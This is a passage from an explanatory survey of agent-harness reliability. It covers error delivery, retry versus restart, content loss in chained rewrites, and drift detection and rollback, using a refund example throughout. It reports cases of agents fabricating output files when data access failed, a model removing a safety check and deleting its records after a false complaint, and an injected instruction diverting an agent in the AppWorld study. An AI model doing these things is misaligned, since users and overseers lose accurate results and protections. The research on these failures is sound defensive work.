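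### How the harness delivers the error

Larger models can react to the same record very differently. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In these controlled tests, the model should repeat the call after a temporary error, supply a corrected value when the error required one, and report a refusal to the user. All the tools only read information.

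When the error stayed in the tool's reply, as it does in most harnesses, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. Repeating the call was the right choice here, so these models had the opposite problem to Gumaan's small models. When Woo and colleagues moved the error into a note in the user's part of the conversation, the same five models handled temporary and correctable errors properly almost every time. Adding a sentence about what to do next also helped five of the six, even when the error stayed in the tool's reply.

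The note first replaced the failed call, which caused a serious problem in one model family. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a refusal in 95% of cases when the harness left the conversation unchanged, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. When the harness kept the failed call and added the note in a new message after it, the model stopped in 100% of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect until the researchers placed it in a new message.

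For all but these two models, keeping or removing the failed call made a difference of at most 0.2 percentage points on the invented tasks. On failures taken from real coding sessions, keeping the call had a clearer advantage for one of the two models tested, with 57.8% correct actions against 45.6% when it was removed. The other model's rates were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. These failures came from only six sessions. For most models, then, the position of the error message mattered more than whether the failed call stayed visible.

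A small test with a coding agent shows that the way a failure is presented to the agent can affect whether it serves the user's goal. The agent had to fetch data, write a result file and run tests, but the data service refused access. Without a note about the failure, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file in 33% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%, with invented contents because neither had any data. When given a note that included an instruction to tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The test had only six tasks per model, and the agent was following explicit guidance, so the results don't show that it understood the error better by itself.

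The guidance can also be dangerous if the harness misclassifies the error. For temporary failures, the model received guidance that repeating the call was expected to succeed. After a timeout on customer A's refund, that advice could lead to a second payment. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting the guidance to calls that are safe to repeat.

### When to continue and when to start again

The best-known evidence for fresh starts is Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*. They measured how the benefit of debugging falls from one attempt to the next and fitted an exponential curve to it:

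E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, t is the number of repairs and λ is the rate of decay. The benefit falls by θ percent after ln(100/(100 − θ))/λ repairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so the benefit halves after 0.62 repairs, which Adnan and Kuhn round up to one. After that one repair, they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts.

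This raised the share of problems Llama 3.1 8B solved from 72.6% to 82.3%. When restarts came after 80% of the benefit had gone, all nine models in the comparison did better than with continuous debugging. When they came at the 50% point, seven did better and two solved about one problem fewer. The restarts didn't use more tokens, and for one model they reduced the total from about 108,000 to 89,000.

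Both approaches had the same problems and number of attempts, so this is better evidence than a falling curve alone. But the problems were short programming exercises, and most of the models were small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all the exercises in essentially two attempts, so a restart couldn't improve its results. The study also didn't compare its mixed strategy with six fresh attempts, which would have shown whether the debugging was worth doing.

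When tokens are limited, restarting a long task can leave too few to finish it. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested coding agents with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. If the harness stopped a run after 20,000 tokens, the new run had 55,000 left. Letting the first run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than any of the 56 restart strategies tested. The main reason was the token limit. Between 91% and 100% of runs needed more than 55,000 tokens to finish, so a new run would usually run out before it could submit a solution, however good its approach.

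*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that a fresh context changed how agents failed but not how often they succeeded. There was one success in 20 attempts in one condition and none in 20 in the other. A test this small can't rule out a useful benefit, but it doesn't support restarting as a general remedy.

Whether an agent should continue from a failed attempt depends on what it can do with its remaining tokens. If a repair has a chance r of producing a right result and uses c tokens, and a fresh attempt has a chance q and uses d tokens, repair is the better next step when r/c is greater than q/d. A short exercise takes few tokens to restart, so even a small improvement in the odds can justify restarting. For a long task, d is large, and q falls sharply if the agent can't finish within the remaining budget. The harness should estimate q from tasks that have already failed once,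 because the first-attempt success rate over all tasks will be too high.

Whether to repair the last attempt or start again also depends on how good that attempt was. If customer A's refund request is right except for a missing reason code, regenerating everything risks getting the amount or invoice wrong. But if the agent keeps submitting the same plan in different words, or has chosen store credit instead of a refund, further repairs start from the wrong idea. A fresh attempt is then more useful, particularly if the harness can detect that recent versions barely differ.

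A restart also has to account for what the earlier attempts changed, because clearing the conversation doesn't restore files or cancel payments. *SWE-Residual* (2026) studies this problem separately by giving agents the same request and budget in a clean workspace and in one left behind by another agent. For customer A, the new attempt should start with the employee's full request, a short description of the error, and a record of any refund or email already sent. It doesn't need to include every failed version of the form.

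## How much is lost when work is regenerated from its own last version?

During a repair, the model usually works from its own last output, rather than from the employee's original request as it would if the harness abandoned the repair and started again. This makes little difference for one retry, but the losses can add up over several, because anything one version drops is missing from the text the model reads next.

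Suppose an agent has to email a customer about her refund, and a check rejects its draft twice for being too long. The first draft includes the word "usually" because some banks are slow.

| Version | Each rewrite starts from the first draft | Each rewrite starts from the last version |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | We have refunded 40 dollars for your March invoice. The money usually arrives within five days. | The same |
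| First rewrite | We refunded your 40 dollars for March. It arrives within five days. | The same |
| Second rewrite | Your 40-dollar refund for March usually arrives within five days. | Your 40-dollar refund for March will arrive within five days. |

Both first rewrites lose the qualifier. In the middle column, the model then rereads the first draft and can restore the qualifier. In the right-hand column, the model could restore it only by guessing, and the email becomes a promise that the shop may not be able to keep.

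If each rewrite has a chance d of dropping a given qualifier, a rewrite made from the first draft keeps it with probability 1 − d, however many attempts came before. If each rewrite is made from the previous one, the probability that the qualifier is still there after n rewrites is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 5%, the tenth rewrite has a 95% chance of containing the qualifier if it was made from the first draft, and about a 60% chance if it was made from the ninth rewrite in such a chain.

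### Measuring loss with edits that cancel out

Measuring the loss in a real chain of edits is difficult because somebody has to know what the document should look like after each one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each edit with its reverse, which it calls a round trip. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the result can be compared with the original and no person has to judge it. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits, each starting from the output of the one before.

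The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. The documents are real and contain 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the task doesn't require. For each field, a program breaks the document into its parts and compares them with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kilograms of butter instead of 200 grams doesn't change the score, but writing 800 grams lowers it. General measures of similarity worked much less well. When the two documents had similar lengths, even using GPT-5.4 as a judge captured less than a quarter of the variation in these scores.

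A round trip can miss errors that cancel out. If a model converts the accounts to euros at the wrong rate and converts them back at the same rate, the score is perfect even though the euro version was wrong. A low score also doesn't show which edit caused the errors. And the method works only for edits that have an exact reverse, which excludes "make this email shorter" and many other changes a rejected draft might need.

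A model could also score well by leaving the document unchanged. To test for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It judged that the model had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of them, but only part in 17%. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

### How much of a document survives

All 19 models lost content. The table shows the scores for six of them and the average for all 19. The last column shows what would have remained after ten round trips if each trip had removed the same proportion as the first.

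| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | After 10 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 1% |
| Average of all 19 | 82.8% | 58.3% | 49.6% | 15% |

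The three best models lost about 25% on average. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored nearly the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can't predict how a model will do in a long chain. The amount lost also depended on the type of document. Seventeen of the models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

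Most of the loss came in sudden drops, although the averages make the decline look steady. For every model, at least 80% of the total loss came from single round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more. Over ten round trips, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's included at least one such drop.

Stronger models also made errors that were harder to notice. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the Claude models' loss was content that was still present but wrong, most of which a check on the document's length would miss.

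When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the final scores fell by an average of 6 points (3 for GPT-5.4). An agent can use such tools to change one line and leave the rest alone, but the models still wrote whole files in about half or more of their edits. They also read two to five times as many input tokens. In its account of the study, IBM points to the longer context and the very basic harness, and suggests giving the model smaller pieces of the document. The study's figures partly support this. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT-5.4 scored 91% after 20 edits to 1,000-token documents and 60% with 10,000-token documents.

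*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from the researchers' employer, Microsoft, describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools, but gives no measurements of this. Newer models may also do better. The final score was 14.7% for GPT-4o and 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions are sixteen months apart. But the problem hasn't gone away. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents edit documents in their native file formats, found that performance fell substantially when tasks required agents to track changes over more steps or preserve the document's structure.

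### Why the loss slows down

The average model lost 17% of the content in the first round trip (IBM gives 18%). If losses had continued at that rate, about 15% of the content would have remained after ten round trips, but just under 50% did.

Part of the gap arises because the average combines very different models. GPT-5 Nano lost 70% in its first round trip and had little left to lose, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3%. If each of the 19 models had continued at its own initial rate, the average after ten round trips would have been 30%. The mix of models therefore explains less than half of the gap.

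The loss also slowed within individual models. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in its first round trip but only 0.8% of the remaining content in its tenth. Some of this slowing probably occurs because some documents lose content faster than others. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% per round trip, the average loss in the first round trip would still be 5.7%, but 65% of the content would remain after ten, compared with 56% if every document lost 5.7% each time. The real documents did vary widely, since 45% of GPT-5.4's runs never had a drop of ten points or more.

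Repeated edits are another cause, which Laban and colleagues tested directly. Most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips reused earlier pairs. In a separate experiment with one set of documents per field, they compared varied edits with one pair repeated ten times. GPT-5.4 finished at 67% with varied edits and 87% with the repeated pair. For the other three models, the gap was 18 to 23 points. A repeated edit seems to do most of its damage early, leaving the document in a form that survives that edit fairly well, but a new kind of edit can then damage something else.

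The decline slowed over relays of 100 edits but didn't stop. GPT-5.4's score fell to 73% after 20 edits and 59% after 100. Assuming a constant rate of decline would greatly overstate the damage, but nothing in these results suggests a level at which documents stop degrading.

### Repeated translation and rephrasing

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the losses depended heavily on the kind of rewriting. They had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news sentence was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. By the second round through Thai, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth, a bus had received a 50,000-dollar fine, and by the hundredth, a small car had received 50,000 dollars in compensation.

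Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each version's statements with the original. With Llama-3.1-8B and news articles, the average rate of factual loss was roughly four times as high through Thai as through French. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. The measure covers only the statements a version contains, so it can miss facts the version leaves out. It might count the loss of "usually" in the refund email only if the judging model treated the firmer statement as false.

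When models and languages were mixed, almost all the damage occurred within ten rounds. In every round, the text passed through French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation. The factual score was 6% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. The loss slowed in this case because the score was already close to zero.

Lowering the temperature reduced the loss. When Llama translated texts into French and back at a temperature close to zero, its factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1.0, the score kept falling. The difference is probably because a model that always chooses its top-scoring token can reach a text that it translates back to exactly the same words, after which nothing changes. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change details also reduced the loss.

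Rephrasing in English didn't avoid the problem. In a test on 30 news articles, the wording quickly drifted from the original. Factual accuracy declined more steadily and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All the models in this study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results show how loss can accumulate, but not how fast it does in current frontier models.

### When each version of the code replaces the last

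Rewriting code can remove a security protection without changing anything the user sees. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed a security review. GPT-4o revised each program in four separate chains of ten revisions, working from the previous version each time. The researchers asked for more speed in one chain, more features in another, better security in a third and simply better code in the fourth. They examined the resulting 400 versions with automated tools and by hand.

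The study's abstract reports its best-known result, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the rest of the paper gives neither the baseline nor the counts needed to check it. The baseline can't be the original programs, because they had no known vulnerabilities. The paper's other figures describe the trend better. The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

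In one chain, the researchers asked GPT-4o only to improve a function that queried a database. By the second round, the model had removed the parameterization that stops the database from treating a user's text as a command. Two rounds later, it was building queries by joining pieces of text, the practice that parameterization is meant to replace. The second version no longer contained the protection, so the model had no example of it to preserve.

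Chains that asked for better security still produced 38 vulnerabilities, compared with 158 in chains that asked for new features. The code became safer overall in 27% of the security rounds, mostly in the first three, but losses in later rounds outweighed those gains.

The study can't show how much of the damage came from rewriting the last version, because many of the prompts also asked for more functions, and more complicated code had more vulnerabilities (a correlation of 0.64). A fairer test would have applied each request to the original program. The model also received no report of the faults it had introduced. In Agyekum and Santos's Terraform loops, models did receive such reports, and security improved on average over the first few repairs.

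*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) gives a possible counterexample. It reports more than 285 automated rounds of work on two software products, with over 1,094 accepted changes and no regressions found. The system compared the software with a fixed specification in every round, used other models to review each change, and paused when quality fell. However, Roy built the system and ran its tests, so "no regressions" means only that those tests found none. The paper also describes 38 unit tests that passed while the feature they covered didn't work at all. Still, the results suggest that work doesn't have to get worse over a long series of changes if it is checked against a standard that the changes don't alter.

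### What applies to retries

None of these experiments measured retries after a failure. The models received another instruction whether or not the last edit had gone well, and no check rejected their work. The results apply most directly to a harness that has the model rewrite the whole output from its last version, without access to the original.

The losses after 20 or 100 edits are larger than most retry loops would cause. In DELEGATE-52, the three best models still scored 89% to 94% after four edits, and few loops need more attempts than that. Many retries also repeat the same instruction, much like the experiment that repeated one pair of edits, which did less damage than varied edits. But if each attempt fails for a different reason, the error messages call for different changes, and the loop becomes more like the varied edits.

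A check may not catch such losses. For customer A's email, a length check would accept both versions of the second rewrite. It might even favor the one without "usually", because dropping the word shortens the email.

An agent's own plan can lose conditions in the same way. Suppose the agent rewrites its plan after each failed step and works from the latest version. The first plan might be to refund 40 dollars, email customer A and leave her subscription alone. If the second plan mentions only the refund and the email, nothing in it gives the agent a reason to protect the subscription in the third. The employee's request may still be in the conversation, in which case the agent could recover the condition from it. In DELEGATE-52, by contrast, each new session contained only the current document and the next instruction.

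The risk also falls if the harness applies a small change instead of having the model rewrite the whole text. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that limits each edit of a manuscript to a set range of lines. It keeps the edit only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence, and otherwise restores the previous version. Lines outside the range can't change, but the model can still drop a qualifier inside it. The live-model test used one model and short manuscripts, so it doesn't show how well the method works on long documents.

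A retry can also damage the source material that a later attempt would need. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that received false complaints about correct work, much as a faulty check might reject a good attempt. In one task, the agent wrote code that stopped contacting a delivery company's system after three consecutive failures. A teammate wrongly blamed this safeguard for a complaint from an outside vendor. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the code and the project's history, found no support for the claim and kept the safeguard. Qwen-3.5-Flash accepted the claim, removed the safeguard and deleted the record of its design. A fresh attempt starting from those files would find neither the safeguard nor the reason for it.

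## How can a change of meaning between attempts be detected and undone?

To detect semantic drift, a harness has to compare each new attempt with the user's original request, not just with the previous attempt. If the agent misread customer A's invoice and wrote 400 dollars, a second attempt with the same amount matches the first but is still wrong. Two attempts can also differ in wording but mean the same thing, as when one memo reads "March refund" and the other "Refund for March invoice". In a chain of rewrites, each version can stay close to the one before it while the tenth is far from what the employee asked for.

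The request is a sentence and the attempt is usually a set of tool calls, so they are hard to compare directly. Developers can measure how similar the texts are, compare individual fields, ask a second model whether they match, or test whether fixed questions still get the same answers.

### Similarity of text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b line up:

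cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity (cos) of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring systems that repeatedly improve their own output, defines semantic drift between the first output and the current one as (1 − cos)/2, and treats a drift of zero as identical meaning.

A toy example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose each word's vector is at right angles to every other word's, and a text's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. "Refund customer A 40 dollars for the March invoice" has nine words. Changing 40 to 400 keeps eight of them, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. The faithful version "Send her 40 dollars back for March" shares four words with the original, so its similarity is 4/√(9 × 7), or 0.50. Real embedding models give related words similar vectors, which raises both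 figures, since "40" and "400" are also related.

Real models handle numbers badly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. Each question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, they did no better than guessing.

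Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a production system's guard, which is meant to detect when a rewritten instruction has changed meaning. The guard raises an alarm if the similarity between the original and the rewrite falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning and 15 that preserved it. The lowest score was 0.83, so it raised no alarms. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

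A stricter threshold wouldn't have fixed this guard, because the harmful rewrites often scored as more similar to the original than the faithful ones. Reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. Frias measured how often a harmful rewrite gets a worse score than a faithful one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For changed quantities, the figure was 16% on one set of texts and 7% on another. Negation can also raise the similarity score. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence and a version with two harmless words added had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

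Embeddings do contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared harmful and faithful rewrites with equal word overlap, the two best of nine model configurations ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time. But Frias could not turn this into a working guard. He fitted a version on other texts, taking word overlap into account, and tested it on the two sets used for the production guard. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on faithful rewrites) was 75% on one set but only 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session. The samples were small, and Frias examined only one production system from end to end. Still, a similarity threshold looks like a poor way to protect a refund amount from changes.

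### Comparing the fields

Comparing fields is much better at catching a wrong amount. The harness records the conditions of the request as separate values (customer A, 40 dollars, the March invoice, a refund, once) and checks each new tool call against them. ACRFence proposes a similar check, but it compares a call with an earlier call, which may already be wrong.

| Change on the second attempt | Does comparing the refund's fields reveal it? |
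|---|---|
| 400 dollars instead of 40 | Yes |
| A reworded memo | No alarm, provided the developer leaves the memo out |
| Store credit instead of a refund | Only if the harness also compares the tool's name |
| A second, identical refund | No, this takes a count of completed refunds |
| A canceled subscription | No, the agent cancels it in a different call |
| An email that promises the money "will arrive" | No, the promise is in free text |

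The comparison also needs the right units, or it would accept a refund of 40 cents. To detect the second refund, the harness needs a record of what the services carried out, like LIMBO's ledger. To detect a change to the subscription, it needs to check whether any call touched the subscription, or compare the subscription's state before and after.

As with ADF-EA's task specification, a person or a model has to turn the employee's sentence into fields. If a model does it and writes 400 by mistake, the harness will reject every correct refund. It is safest to fill in the fields before the first attempt, when no error message can influence the values, and to show the values to the employee.

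### A second model as judge

A second model can read the email and the refund together and needs no list of fields, but it can only judge what it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four of the fault types changed what the agent did but not its final reply. A judge with 14 billion parameters, given only the customer's request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

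The judge could not see the faults in that test, because its input was the same as for the correct run. It would be expected to flag the correct run just as often, so its alarms don't show partial success. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate of alarms on the matching correct runs. When the same judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the difference between its alarm rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. Detection therefore depends heavily on what the judge reads and what it has to look for. Judges will probably do worse on real runs, because these were single planted faults in a tidy simulation.

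A judge checking customer A's refund would therefore need the employee's request, the tool calls and the services' responses. From the agent's closing message alone, "I've refunded customer A and emailed her", it couldn't tell whether the refund was 40 dollars or 400. Even a judge that sees the tool calls may miss a wrong value in them. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls this failure "argument blindness" and tests for it by corrupting the values in correct runs.

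An uninformed judge does more damage inside a retry loop, where the agent acts on its verdicts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system revised its output based on the verdicts of a judge that hadn't seen the material the output had to respect. On two of three test sets, the final output was worse than the original. Giving the judge about a tenth of the material, the part closest to the claims in question, provided almost all the benefit. For a short request like the employee's, the harness can give the judge the whole text.

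### When people, metrics and models disagree

Russell (2026), in *When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines*, compared human judgment, embedding metrics and language models on 1,032 news headlines and snippets about ten events, grouped into 37 one-day windows. The question for each window was whether the coverage had changed its frame since the previous window, for example from an accident to an attack. Two people answered separately, and their disagreements were then settled to produce a reference answer, which had 17 windows with a shift and 20 without.

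The best metric combined the cosine distance from the event's first window with the share of key terms that had changed since the previous window. It gave a window with a shift a higher score than one without in 91% of pairs, compared with 89% for cosine distance alone.

This may not contradict Frias, because the two studies measured different changes. Most of the vocabulary changes when coverage moves from an accident to an attack, but almost none does when 40 becomes 400. An embedding metric might therefore detect that an agent has started on a different task, but not that it is refunding the wrong amount.

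Russell's figure may also be too favorable. The description suggests that the 37 windows include each event's first window. If so, up to ten of the windows without a shift were easy cases, because a first window's distance from itself is zero.

The best language model, GPT-5.5 limited to "yes" or "no" answers, raised no false alarms but missed 8 of the 17 shifts. It agreed with the reference in 78% of windows, compared with 84% and 89% for the two people. Russell concludes that people are more reliable, but the reference was built from those two people's answers, which favors them. They agreed with each other in 78% of windows, the same rate at which GPT-5.5 agreed with the reference. When GPT-5.5 could also answer "uncertain", its agreement with the reference dropped to 54%.

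In windows where only the metric reported a shift, the reference confirmed it at least 87.5% of the time, compared with at most 25% where only the model reported one. Russell proposes sending cases to a person when the metric is high or the signals disagree, and letting the stable ones through. But 20% of the windows that looked most stable also contained a shift, and Russell set the thresholds on the same 37 windows used to test them. For retries, where a harmful change may be a single digit, the metric would be the weaker signal, so a warning from the model alone would deserve more weight than Russell gives it.

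### Questions whose answers must stay the same

One can check whether two texts mean the same by asking specific questions about them and comparing the answers, instead of asking a judge directly. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) applies this method when companies replace old software. Developers build the new program from a written specification of what the old one does. If the specification is wrong, the new program will be too.

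Each probe consists of a question about the program's behavior and a reference answer taken from its code. In one example, the code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000. If the specification says 20%, the probe reveals a contradiction. If the specification doesn't mention the discount for premium customers, a question about it reveals a gap. Separate model calls do the work, and each sees only part of the material:

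| Task | What the model reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Write the probe | The code, or a fact that a program extracted from it | A question and a reference answer |
| Answer the question | The question and the specification, but not the code | An answer, and whether the specification supports it |
| Compare | The question and both answers | Agreement or disagreement |
| Revise | The specification and the failed probes | A complete new specification |

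The fidelity score is the share of questions on which the answers agree. The questions may cover only behavior that matters outside the program, such as what users see, changes to business records and messages to other systems. The reviser adds what is missing and corrects or deletes what is contradictory. Each revision uses new questions, and progress is measured on a fixed set that the reviser never sees.

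On 15 programs from a public credit-card application, seven revisions of the specification raised the score on 911 held-out questions from 0.587 to 0.885. Contradictions fell from 120 to 46 and gaps from 256 to 59. When the model made its revisions by rereading the code, without probes, the score reached only 0.817. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, judged the answers and made the revisions. Erata and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation.

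The reviser returns the whole document each time, so it can also damage correct parts. If F is the current score, π the share of failing probes that a revision repairs and r the share of agreeing probes that it breaks, the next score is

(1 − r)F + π(1 − F)

The share of probes in agreement, F, stops rising when it reaches π/(π + r), where π is the fraction of failures that a revision repairs and r is the fraction of agreements that it breaks. On 13 of the programs, the first revision repaired 63% of the failures and broke 5% of the agreements. The last revision repaired 37% and broke 3%, which gives a limit of about 0.93, close to where F had settled. Across all 15 programs, the last revision repaired 21 probes and broke 21.

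A score can also rise because a revision introduced an error. One specification correctly stated that leaving the administrator's menu takes the user to the sign-on screen, but the reference answer for a probe about this exit wrongly gave the previous screen as the destination. A program had extracted that answer from a routine shared by several exits, without accounting for an instruction that sets the destination for this one. The comparison reported a contradiction, the reviser changed the correct requirement to match the wrong answer, and the probe then counted as an improvement.

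An expert, using AI-drafted assessments, checked a sample against the code and found only one wrong reference answer in 120. But 27 of 120 verdicts on the original specifications were wrong, and 5 of 30 edits introduced an incorrect claim. The score is therefore useful for finding where a document needs attention, but an edit that raises it still needs to be checked against the source.

Erata and colleagues detected a similar change, though not between retries, by using probes to compare two versions of a specification with the original code. For a private system of 352 programs, the first version scored 0.857. A further processing step produced a more abstract version that scored 0.426, mainly because it left out behavior that the first had described.

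For customer A, the harness could use the employee's message to prepare its questions before the first attempt. They would cover who receives the money, how much, for which invoice, whether she gets money or credit, how many times, and what happens to her subscription. After each retry, a model would answer them using only the planned or completed tool calls. If the plan had lost the condition about the subscription, the model would have no answer to the last question, whereas measuring the similarity between two plans might not reveal the loss. The comparison of answers would have to be stricter than the one Erata and colleagues used, which could accept a general statement in place of an exact figure and so might treat "a refund" as matching "40 dollars".

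### Can one score track an agent's stability?

Rath proposes monitoring agents with an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1. The measures fall into four groups of three: consistency of responses (weighted 0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25), and limits on behavior, such as how often people have to intervene (0.20). Measures within a group have equal weight. The agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. An agent counts as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

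The index's published numbers come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, mentioned earlier. Rath modeled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models and generated the correct answers from the simulation's settings. The methods section describes the observation periods as simulated, although the limitations section's references to financial services data and observation windows of up to 18 months could suggest a field study. The best-known result, a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% among drifting agents, therefore reflects the simulation's assumptions.

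The index is also a poor fit for retries. A refund takes only a handful of steps, far fewer than one window covers. The index uses the agent's own early behavior as its baseline, so an agent that made the same mistake from the start would look stable. A single serious fault also barely lowers the index. If an agent that handles refunds all day begins to send wrong amounts, and the measure for tool values drops from 1 to 0 while the other eleven stay at 1, the index falls by 0.25/3, to about 0.92, which is still well above the alarm level.

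The intent-drift score in *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* is also a single score. It reportedly has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings of long dialogues and planning tasks, while Rath's index lacks evidence from human judgment. But a general score can't show which condition of the request has changed, and the harness needs that information to undo the change.

### Walking back to the last sound step

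Once something has flagged a problem, the harness has to find where it began and what the agent has changed since. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, train a small model to do this in a fixed sequence of tasks, separately from the agent. It starts from a suspected step supplied by an outside detector and works backward:

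1. It decides whether the step served the original task.
2. If not, it lists the changes that the step made (the writes) and any irrelevant reads.
3. For each write, it looks up the tool's documentation and judges whether another call could reverse it.
4. It moves to the previous step, and stops after finding several sound steps in a row, since a single one could be a coincidence.
5. It either returns the agent to the point before the drift or sends a report to a person.

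Suppose a detector flags the email the agent sent customer A in the earlier case, where it gave her store credit because the refund tool was unavailable. The email and the credit don't match her request, but the failed refund and the invoice lookup before it do. The walk therefore ends at the failed refund, with the email and the credit on the list of writes. If the harness only returned the agent to the step before the credit, the agent might now succeed with the refund, and customer A would have both a 40-dollar refund and 40 dollars of credit.

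El Hamraoui and colleagues' system rewinds the agent only if the drifted steps changed nothing. If it finds any write, even a reversible one, it hands the case to a person. Its report can identify writes that look reversible, but the paper leaves the calls that would undo them to future work.

They tested the rewinding on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Venmo. To cause drift, they inserted a malicious instruction that diverted the agent to a different, read-only task. The instruction disappeared after the rewind in one setting and remained in the other, for example in a mailbox that the agent would read again. When it remained, the recovery model also had to write a warning for the next attempt. The table shows how much of the tasks the agents completed.

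| Instruction and agent | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Recovery by the small trained model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears, GPT-4o | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Remains, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Remains, GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The small model, Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters, restored most of GPT-4o's performance. The researchers tested it without the training only in the first setting, where it restored none. GPT-4o-mini recovered less, partly because it often failed to use the warning. A retry after an outage also needs such a warning. If the refund tool is still unavailable when the agent returns to the earlier step, the agent will get the same error and may choose store credit again.

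The 45% score is higher than the score without drift, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little with only 40 tasks. The researchers also left out tasks that the recovery model wrongly passed to a person, which makes the results look better. An agent that has switched to a completely different task is also much easier to diagnose than one that has changed an amount.

The method also depends on the detector. The walk only goes backward from the suspected step, so the list would miss any writes the agent made after it. The walk could also stop too early. El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can drift, return to the task and drift again, but they designed their system assuming that this doesn't happen. If the agent refunded 400 dollars and then took several correct steps before the flagged one, the walk could end before reaching the refund.

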